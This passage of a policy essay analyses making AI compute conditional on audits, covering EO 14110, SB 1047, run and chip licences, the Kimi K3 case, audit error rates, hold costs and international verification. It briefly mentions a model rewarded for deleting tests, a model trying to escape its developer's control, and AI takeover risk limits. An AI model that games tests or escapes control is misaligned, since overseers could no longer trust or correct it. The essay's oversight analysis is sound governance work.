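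The United States twice came close to building parts of this system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 focused on reporting. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further by combining audits with duties on the operators of large computing clusters.

| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Report runs above 10^26 operations, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests | Hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026, for models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million to train |
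| Cluster operators | Report the location and power of large clusters; report foreign customers who train very large models | Identify large customers, ask whether they intend to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years |
| Power to stop a customer | Only foreign customers or countries linked to malicious hacking | Operators must be able to shut down a customer's training promptly |

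President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report extensively but provided no way to check their answers, as Heim and colleagues pointed out in 2024. It also did not explicitly let the government require a cloud provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be dangerous. Providers did not have to report on domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

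SB 1047 had almost everything needed to make access to chips conditional on an audit. It would have required developers to be audited, and providers to know their customers and be able to shut down a customer's computing. But a provider would not have had to ask for the audit report before renting out chips, and a bad report would not by itself have triggered a shutdown. California's attorney general could have read the report and gone to court, which is slower than refusing a contract. One extra clause, forbidding providers to supply a covered run without a current audit, would have made access conditional.

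Both measures defined a large cluster as one capable of 10^20 operations per second. That is 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each, or 50,000 if the regulator counts their 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. The 30,000-chip cluster in the larger example would have been too small by either count, but at 40% utilisation it could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 96 days. A customer could therefore have passed the developer threshold on a cluster whose operator had no duty to ask questions. A rule that connects audits to compute would need a lower threshold for clusters, or one that accounted for the length of the rental.

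### Permits for data centres and licences for runs

A data centre with 100,000 chips needs about 150 megawatts, so its operator must get a grid connection and permission to build. The authority granting permission could require the operator to host large training runs only if the runs have passed an audit. A county planning office could check for an approved auditor's certificate, even though it couldn't judge a training log itself.

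An authority grants a building permit once, but the data centre then hosts many runs over several years, so a renewable operating licence would fit better. Heim and colleagues suggest licensing compute providers in the way that governments license the operators of other critical infrastructure. However, suspending a licence over one bad run would also cut off all the customers the site serves. In the earlier accounts of a developer with 100,000 chips, a declared run took up 10% of the chip time over 90 days, while serving customers took up 60%. The licensing agency could instead order the operator to stop the run, and suspend the licence only if the operator refuses.

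Some governments are starting with disclosure. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. An auditor could compare those figures with an operator's own accounts, but disclosure alone doesn't make access to chips or data centres conditional.

Licensing individual runs would regulate training more directly. Before starting a run above, say, 10^26 FLOP, a developer would submit its plan, its stopping points and the audit of its previous run to a regulator, and would need the regulator's approval to begin.

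The regulator could also issue the licence in stages. A developer planning 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP might get permission for the first 5 × 10^25, then need an auditor's approval of the latest checkpoint before each further 5 × 10^25. On 100,000 chips, each stage would last about 14.5 days. The auditor would have to test an earlier checkpoint while training continued, or the chips would sit idle at the end of each stage.

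A run licence alone can't stop a developer with chips from starting a run without one, and the regulator could then respond only with fines and court orders. The licence becomes an access condition when someone else refuses to supply chips or power without it. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which providers pause a run that exceeds the compute its approvals allow.

### Licences inside the chip

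A chip could enforce the condition itself. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, is mainly about verifying where exported chips are. Its sponsor has described a more ambitious future in which chips work only under cryptographic licences that expire, according to Alvarez & Marsal, who compare this to the licences that already control chip-design software. Such a system might work as follows:

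1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent identity and a key for recognising messages signed by the licensing body.
2. The licensing body signs a licence for that chip, good for a certain number of operations.
3. The chip counts its operations and slows down or stops when it reaches the limit.
4. The licensing body issues a new licence after the auditor approves the next stage.

A limit on operations may be more reliable than an expiry date, because the owner of a chip with no outside connection could set its clock back. The developer that claimed its run would use no more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP would get a licence for 1.67 × 10^21 operations on each of its 30,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a chip would use up its licence after 48 days, two days after the declared end of pretraining. A hidden reinforcement learning phase on the same chips would therefore stop soon after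 it began.

However, the chip counts operations but does not record what they are for. A developer with another 70,000 licensed chips for serving customers could move the hidden phase to those. The licensing body would have to set the limits for all the developer's chips together, and the auditor would still have to account for how the developer used them.

Anyone who stole the signing key could license any chip, and a government that held it could shut down another country's data centres by refusing to renew their licences. Foreign buyers would have good reason to prefer chips without this feature, even slower ones. Splitting the key so that two bodies had to sign each licence would protect against a single thief but would give either body a veto. The system would also not cover the many chips already in use that lack the necessary hardware.

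### Developers that own their chips

Most of these controls are designed for developers that depend on someone else for chips or data centres. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its own models on them in its own data centres, so there is no cloud contract for a provider to cancel. If the chips carried licences, Google would be designing the mechanism meant to restrict it.

Heim and colleagues insist that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its compute "internal provision" or by not counting itself as a customer. They recognise that this is hard to enforce, since the provider and the developer both profit from faster progress and have an unusually strong incentive to agree on a false report. Providers with close financial ties to a developer raise the same concern. Heim and colleagues suggest extra outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection, and in the longer term, rules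 that keep providers sufficiently independent of the developers they supply.

Competition makes the problem worse, because Google also rents computing power to its rival Anthropic. If the law relied on providers to check audit certificates, Google would have to decide whether a rival's certificate was good enough, and could delay the rival's run by asking more questions. Nobody outside Google could delay Google's own runs in the same way. A regulator could reduce this unfairness by judging the certificates itself, so that providers only had to look them up in a register.

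Google still depends on other companies to manufacture the chips it designs. According to Holland & Knight, the US export rule of November 2026 already restricts what chip factories may ship for designers that the government hasn't approved or authorised. A government could add an audit to such a condition, but cutting off chips would take effect slowly. If Google replaced a quarter of its chips each year, it would still have three-quarters of them a year after a factory stopped deliveries. A power company could stop a training run within minutes, but it would also cut off Google's search engine or email if they shared the site.

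When a developer controls its own chips, as Google does, a run licence is mostly a duty backed by penalties, because the regulator relies on the company to obey its orders. The regulator could change that by requiring Google to put runs above the threshold in separate buildings with their own power supply, where an outside inspector could read the meters and have the electricity cut off without affecting anything else. This would be expensive to add to existing data centres but much cheaper to include in the design of new ones.

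## Whether an audit condition on compute would work

Separate buildings and outside meters are worth paying for only if an audit condition does more good than harm. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. Dangerous models take a lot of compute to train.
2. Someone can withhold that compute.
3. Audits can tell acceptable runs from unacceptable ones.
4. The harm prevented outweighs the cost of delays and mistakes.

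An audit condition on compute would miss the runs that matter most if dangerous models took little compute to train or banned chips were easy to get. If audits were often wrong or delays were very expensive, it would mostly hurt developers who had followed the rules.

### Cheaper training and Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company with roughly 300 employees, released a model called Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models. Days earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs had too little compute to reach the frontier. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, says the shortage forced the company to focus on fundamental research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). If a small company can get this close to the frontier with limited compute, a condition that applies only to very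 large runs will miss a larger number of dangerous models every year, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models already suggested.

But K3 was a large project. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot had to combine Nvidia chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single one had enough, according to a report by The Information summarised in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Other Chinese developers also complain about chips more than anything else. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* quotes leaked remarks by Liang Wenfeng, head of DeepSeek, who said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. A job that takes 200,000 chips 30 days would take 16,000 chips 375 days.

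K3 may also have benefited from compute that somebody else paid for. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. The Next Web noted that he offered no evidence, and *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers quickly objected, some pointing to K3's own technical innovations. Anthropic published some evidence in September. It said that Moonshot had used 5,380 fake accounts and, in one case, had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude models, mostly Opus, and later trained on the answers (The Insider, *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*). China's commerce ministry called similar accusations from American agencies groundless, and Moonshot declined to comment on them, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of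 AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

If each of those answers ran to 10,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected 3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of a 10-trillion-token training set. Even that small share could matter, because a strong model's worked solutions can teach a weaker one far more than ordinary text does. An auditor with access to Moonshot's data records, which nobody outside the company has seen, could find out how much the answers contributed.

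The first premise is probably true of the first model to reach a dangerous level of capability, and less true of the models that imitate it. An audit condition could delay the spread of a capability by a year or two, which is valuable if people use the time to prepare defences.

### Compute abroad

There are three accounts of where Moonshot got its chips. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios alleged it had used banned GB300 chips in Thailand, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account. The Information's sources described chips pooled from Chinese cloud providers. The Next Web reported an arrangement with Alibaba for about 20,000 of Nvidia's older Hopper chips, in an unknown location. All three could be partly true, since a developer can use different clusters for different jobs.

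Many chips have reached China despite the export rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled, roughly a third of China's total compute. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, those chips could together complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in four to five days. They are probably scattered among many owners, which makes using them all in one run impractical, but a developer would need only a small fraction of them to complete the same run in a few months.

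Withholding compute can work even if a developer can still get some. Moonshot had so few chips to spare that it stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of K3's launch, and it couldn't earn money from any chip it was using for training. For American developers, the condition would also have to apply to the company and its parent wherever they rent chips. Otherwise, a developer that failed an audit in Virginia could resume the run in Thailand.

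A condition that binds only American developers might help Chinese ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*, puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to copy. A 14-day hold on every American developer would use up between 6% and 12% of that lead. A hold on one developer would shorten the lead much less, since its competitors would carry on.

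### How often a failed audit would be wrong

Audits make two kinds of mistake, and when breaches are rare, most failed audits can be mistakes even if the auditors are fairly good. Suppose developers carry out 20 large runs a year and one of them breaks the rules. Auditors catch 80% of breaches and wrongly fail 10% of the other runs. In an average year:

| | Runs that break the rules | Runs that follow them | Total |
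| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fail the audit | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Pass the audit | 0.2 | 17.1 | 17.3 |
| Total | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Only 0.8 of the 2.7 failures, or about 30%, are true breaches, so a regulator that cut off the chips after every failed audit would be wrong more than two times in three. Still, a failed audit raises the chance that a particular run broke the rules from 5% to 30%, which is a good reason to check the run again but not enough to justify ending it.

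The better the condition deters violations, the larger the share of failed audits that are false alarms. If only one run in 100 broke the rules, just 7% of failed audits would be true breaches, and developers would complain, accurately, that nearly all the runs that failed had followed the rules.

Error rates would also differ between rules. An auditor with the scheduler's records would seldom mistake a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for one above 10^26, but auditors judging whether a developer's safeguards were adequate might disagree about far more than 10% of runs. The third premise is therefore much more likely to hold for rules about quantities and procedures, such as a requirement that a named person sign the test results before the run resumes, than for rules about acceptable risk.

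### The price of a hold

A 14-day hold on 100,000 chips idles 33.6 million chip-hours, which cost $84 million at $2.50 each, a price that is now low. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* reports that the market rate for an H100 rose from slightly under $2 an hour at the start of 2026 to nearly $3 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that since October the cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 without a long contract and $9.50 for a B300, a much newer chip.

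| Price per chip-hour | Basis | Cost of a 14-day hold on 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.50 | Round figure for the examples below | $84 million |
| $3.00 | H100, market rate in August 2026 | $101 million |
| $4.50 | H100, Nebius list price | $151 million |
| $5.50 to $5.80 | B200, market rate in August 2026 | $185 million to $195 million |
| $9.50 | B300, Nebius list price | $319 million |

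The newer chips do more work per hour, so a run needs fewer of them. Companies with older fixed-price contracts also pay less than the market rate. Still, prices have kept climbing, with B200 rents up 120% from January to October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

At $84 million each, 2.7 holds a year would cost $227 million, and developers who had followed the rules would bear $160 million of that. The total works out to about $284 million for each breach caught. Twenty audits at $1 million each would add only $20 million.

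Whether the holds are worth their cost depends on what the breaches would have led to. If the worst outcome were $1 billion in damage, the holds would break even only if 28% of the breaches caught would otherwise have caused it. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the figure is about 0.3%. Supporters of audit conditions are mostly concerned with disasters at least that large. Nobody has measured the probability of one, so the fourth premise depends on a judgement about which reasonable people differ widely. The calculation also assumes that the developer uses the hold to fix the problem.

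Holding chips for an audit costs a developer the most if the chips sit idle. A developer with customers can use the held chips to serve them, and the strong demand that has pushed up prices makes that easier, but the developer can't recover the lost time.

### Graduated responses, deadlines and appeals

Since a first failed audit is usually wrong, it should lead to a second audit before a hold. If a second auditor re-examines the 2.7 failed runs with the same accuracy and makes independent mistakes, 0.83 runs fail again, and 77% of those are true breaches. The cost of mistaken holds falls from $160 million a year to $16 million, but the two audits together catch only 64% of breaches instead of 80%.

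A second audit is much less useful if its errors are not independent of the first's. If the rule is ambiguous, the second auditor may well misread it the same way as the first. If the second auditor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 40% of the runs that failed both audits would be true breaches. Clearer rules would then help more than a third auditor.

A scheme built on these numbers might look like this:

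| Finding | Response | Time limit | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A missing log or small discrepancy | The developer explains it while the run continues | 3 days | The auditor |
| A discrepancy that could hide a breach | A second auditor, chosen by lottery, checks it; the run continues, but nobody may use the new weights | 5 days | The regulator's staff |
| Both auditors find a breach | The run stops at its latest checkpoint | 14 days, renewable only on new evidence | A named official, who gives written reasons |
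| Evidence of imminent catastrophe | The run stops at once | A hearing within days | The same official, then a court |

Letting the run continue during the second check is also risky, because 100,000 chips add about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training in five days. The extra training hardly matters if the suspected fault is in the paperwork, but it could matter enormously if the model may be trying to escape its developer's control, so the scheme needs a way to stop a run immediately.

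An audit deadline needs a rule for what happens if the auditor misses it. If the run may then go ahead, a developer can benefit from delaying the auditor with unnecessary documents. If the run must wait, a slow auditor costs the developer $6 million a day, even if the auditor has found no problems. One compromise would let the run continue only to its next stopping point, which gives both sides a reason to finish the audit.

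An appeal must be fast to be useful. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that requested a hearing on the first day of a provisional order could wait 30 days for a decision. Leaving all its chips idle for that long would cost $180 million, and the example run takes only 43 days in total. Amuse on X argues that a small developer may not survive the wait, because its investors and engineers leave. The newsletter calls for early review of any decision that halts development, with whoever made the decision required to explain it. This is sensible for ordinary breaches. In an emergency, an official may have to act on incomplete evidence, and a short first order with a quick hearing is probably the best available protection.

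An official, not the auditor, should make the final decision. An auditor can establish that a grader rewarded the model for deleting tests, but weighing an $84 million delay against a small chance of disaster is a political choice. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly says that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to redirect resources across the industry. If the auditor's finding is public, an official who ignores it will at least have to explain why.

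### Rules for dividing a company's compute

The AI Futures Project would avoid much of this argument by regulating how a company uses all its chips, so that nobody has to decide whether a particular run is dangerous. Its example figures are at least 70% of compute for serving outside customers, at least 25% for published safety research, and at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check these percentages.

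Publication is meant to solve the problem of telling safety research from capabilities research. A company that did capabilities research under the safety heading would pay for all of it and then give the results to its competitors. By default, the company would publish all the results and nearly all the code. Researchers could appeal to the auditors to keep more private, but the auditors would make sure any progress on capabilities was still published. The company would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since it could otherwise pay another firm to produce its reinforcement learning attempts.

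The developer with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days over 90 days, of which the rules would leave 450,000 for capabilities research. In the earlier accounts of this developer, a single training run on 15,000 chips for 60 days took twice that, or 900,000 chip-days. Even if the developer ran no experiments, it could use at most about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for training in the 90 days. A developer with a million chips could still use ten times as much, so the largest company would keep its advantage.

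The remaining 5% is also smaller than the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve in auditing a company's compute. A company that reported exactly 5% could be using 11%, more than twice its allowance. The AI Futures Project suggests that harsh penalties and interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify the shares, though it would still prefer auditors on site. These measures may deter a large fraud, but they would not give an auditor enough evidence to certify that the company used 5%. The project's recommendation to start with a low minimum for safety research is easier to defend. It proposes 5% at first, so that little is lost if companies waste or misuse the compute, and trials of up to 20%.

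The project admits that a fixed share slows progress mostly at lower levels of capability, while its forecasters most want extra time later, once AI is doing the research. One alternative would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training, a much longer wait than Amodei proposed. In the long run, the project would prefer to limit risk itself, using the average of several independent assessors' estimates. Its example is a limit of roughly 1% per company per month on the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Three companies at that limit for a year would together run a risk of about 30%, if the risks were independent. That is alarming, and no auditor today could tell whether a company's monthly risk was 1% or 3%.

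### Preparing without committing

In the Institute for Progress's August 2026 report, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favor building the means to slow AI research without deciding in advance to use them. They accept that companies are automating their research quickly, but find that people understand much less about how far this will speed up AI or what risks it will bring. They aren't certain the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides, especially if the government does it badly.

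Their alternative is a set of "if-then" thresholds. Officials would specify beforehand which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers, improving safety or strengthening society's defences. This would cost less than a hold because the chips would stay in use.

Any policy adopted now should also meet five criteria. It should target only serious and irreversible harms, not slow the spread of existing AI, be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small, not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. Practice audits and better measuring equipment would meet these criteria, but a compulsory hold after every failed audit would not, because holding safe runs by mistake would cost $160 million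 a year even if no run was ever dangerous.

The 23 recommendations include a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, with test equipment, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre. They also include at least $84 million a year for CAISI. A single 14-day hold also costs $84 million at $2.50 per chip-hour.

The Institute wants CAISI to write guidelines but doesn't ask anyone to commit to following them, so if a company crossed a threshold, the only result would be a discussion about what to do. The company would have a strong incentive to dispute the measurement, and METR and Anthropic have already disagreed over whether one of Anthropic's own thresholds had been crossed. A law could reduce the delay by specifying in advance who decides, how many days they have and what happens if they don't decide, without dictating the outcome.

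### Incumbents, political misuse and antitrust

Large companies can comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. Amuse on X cites a 2025 Cato Institute study by Joshua Levine, which treats auditing procedures as a natural place for established firms to capture their regulator. The audit fee contributes little to the large companies' advantage. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $174 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, so a $1 million audit adds only 0.6%, which any company able to fund the run could afford.

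Delay is the more serious problem. During a hold, a large developer can use its idle chips to serve millions of customers, but a new company that has rented a cluster for its first model has no customers and may lose the whole $84 million. The government could compensate developers for mistaken holds. With second checks, this would cost about $16 million a year. It would give officials a reason to avoid false alarms, though it might also make them too timid. Amuse on X also proposes that assessors publish their waiting times, which would at least expose a queue that was keeping competitors out.

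The AI Futures Project chose its rules partly out of concern about political misuse. A government that wanted to punish a company could pressure assessors to call the company's models too risky, and nobody could prove that their judgement was biased. A limit on compute shares applies to every company equally, and a bribe to overlook a violation is easier to detect because the numbers are either right or wrong. This is a good argument for simple rules, but even simple rules have exceptions, and someone has to decide which customers count as outsiders and which code may stay secret.

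A government can also misuse the power by refusing to use it. In September, President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. According to Transformer, the Secretary of Commerce would be the only person in the federal government who could suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act. Even the president couldn't, but the Secretary works for the president and is unlikely to defy him for long. Public audit findings and a right of appeal offer some protection against a partisan hold, but they can't force a reluctant official to impose a justified one.

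The antitrust objection applies mainly to conditions that companies agree among themselves. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging cooperation and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. They say the slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They accept that safety may require slower development, but call the plan a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

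Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said the work didn't need to wait for one.

The legal risk of an audit condition depends heavily on how it is imposed. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed privately to refuse chips to any developer without an audit certificate, a rejected developer could argue that competitors had conspired to shut it out. If a law required the refusal, each provider would be obeying that law. A provider that adopted the policy alone would probably also be safer than one that coordinated with its rivals, but developers could take their runs to a less demanding provider.

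### Inspections between rival states

A condition that covered both American and Chinese developers would remove the worry about losing the lead, but each government would have to let the other check its runs. War on the Rocks considers a fairly modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare every run above a set size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. This would give each side warning of what the other was doing without requiring either to limit its runs.

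Even this faces a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is so rare. The access that reassures one side can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. A large cluster may do commercial, scientific and military work on the same chips. To check the size of one run, inspectors might ask for chip counts, network layouts and records of use. That information could reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites matter to its armed forces.

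Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because AI that is good at detecting a hidden run is also good at drawing conclusions from harmless data. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips issues a daily certificate of how much training it has done. A rival could see a 43-day run begin and predict roughly when the next model would be ready. Quarterly certificates would reveal less, but the same site can complete an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so the warning could come two months after the run ended. Inspectors can also store the data and analyse it years later with stronger AI. If the two sides reduce what they share, politicians at home can use the remaining doubt to demand more access.

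War on the Rocks proposes "filterability," meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. It regards the feasibility of such a system against a hostile state as conjecture.

Researchers who study verification are more hopeful. *Verification for International AI Governance* accepts that transparency and security conflict, but argues that the severity depends on the method. A check would create no conflict if it revealed only whether a country had complied, or if the other side's spies already knew any other secrets it exposed. The paper's main proposal, like Cankaya's, combines simple monitoring devices with a jointly verified site for checking sensitive records. The Oxford researchers also describe ways to monitor chips closely while hiding their location, which should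 matter to armed forces that fear an attack on the chips. They judge that countries can't verify rules for data centres today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips, another check that reveals relatively little. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections inside it and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could still carry answers to customers, since a group that writes 100,000 tokens a second needs only about 0.4 megabytes a second to send them. But it would slow training across groups, because one full exchange of updates for a model with 500 billion weights takes about a terabyte, which would need more than 11 days at 1 megabyte a second. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see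 any code. Training methods that compress the updates or exchange them less often would make the limit less effective, and the chips could still generate attempts at tasks for use in reinforcement learning elsewhere.

Most of this equipment needs years of development. The same paper suggests that physical inspections can often substitute for it in the meantime, and inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost at once. But inspections also expose the most secrets, so governments that want an agreement soon would have to accept more intrusion than if they waited for better hardware.

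Governments could limit the damage by keeping military computing at separate sites and exempting it, but the exemption would have to be very small. If a country had 2 million advanced chips and exempted 5% of them, its armed forces would have 100,000 unaudited chips, enough for an undeclared training run of 10^26 FLOP every month.
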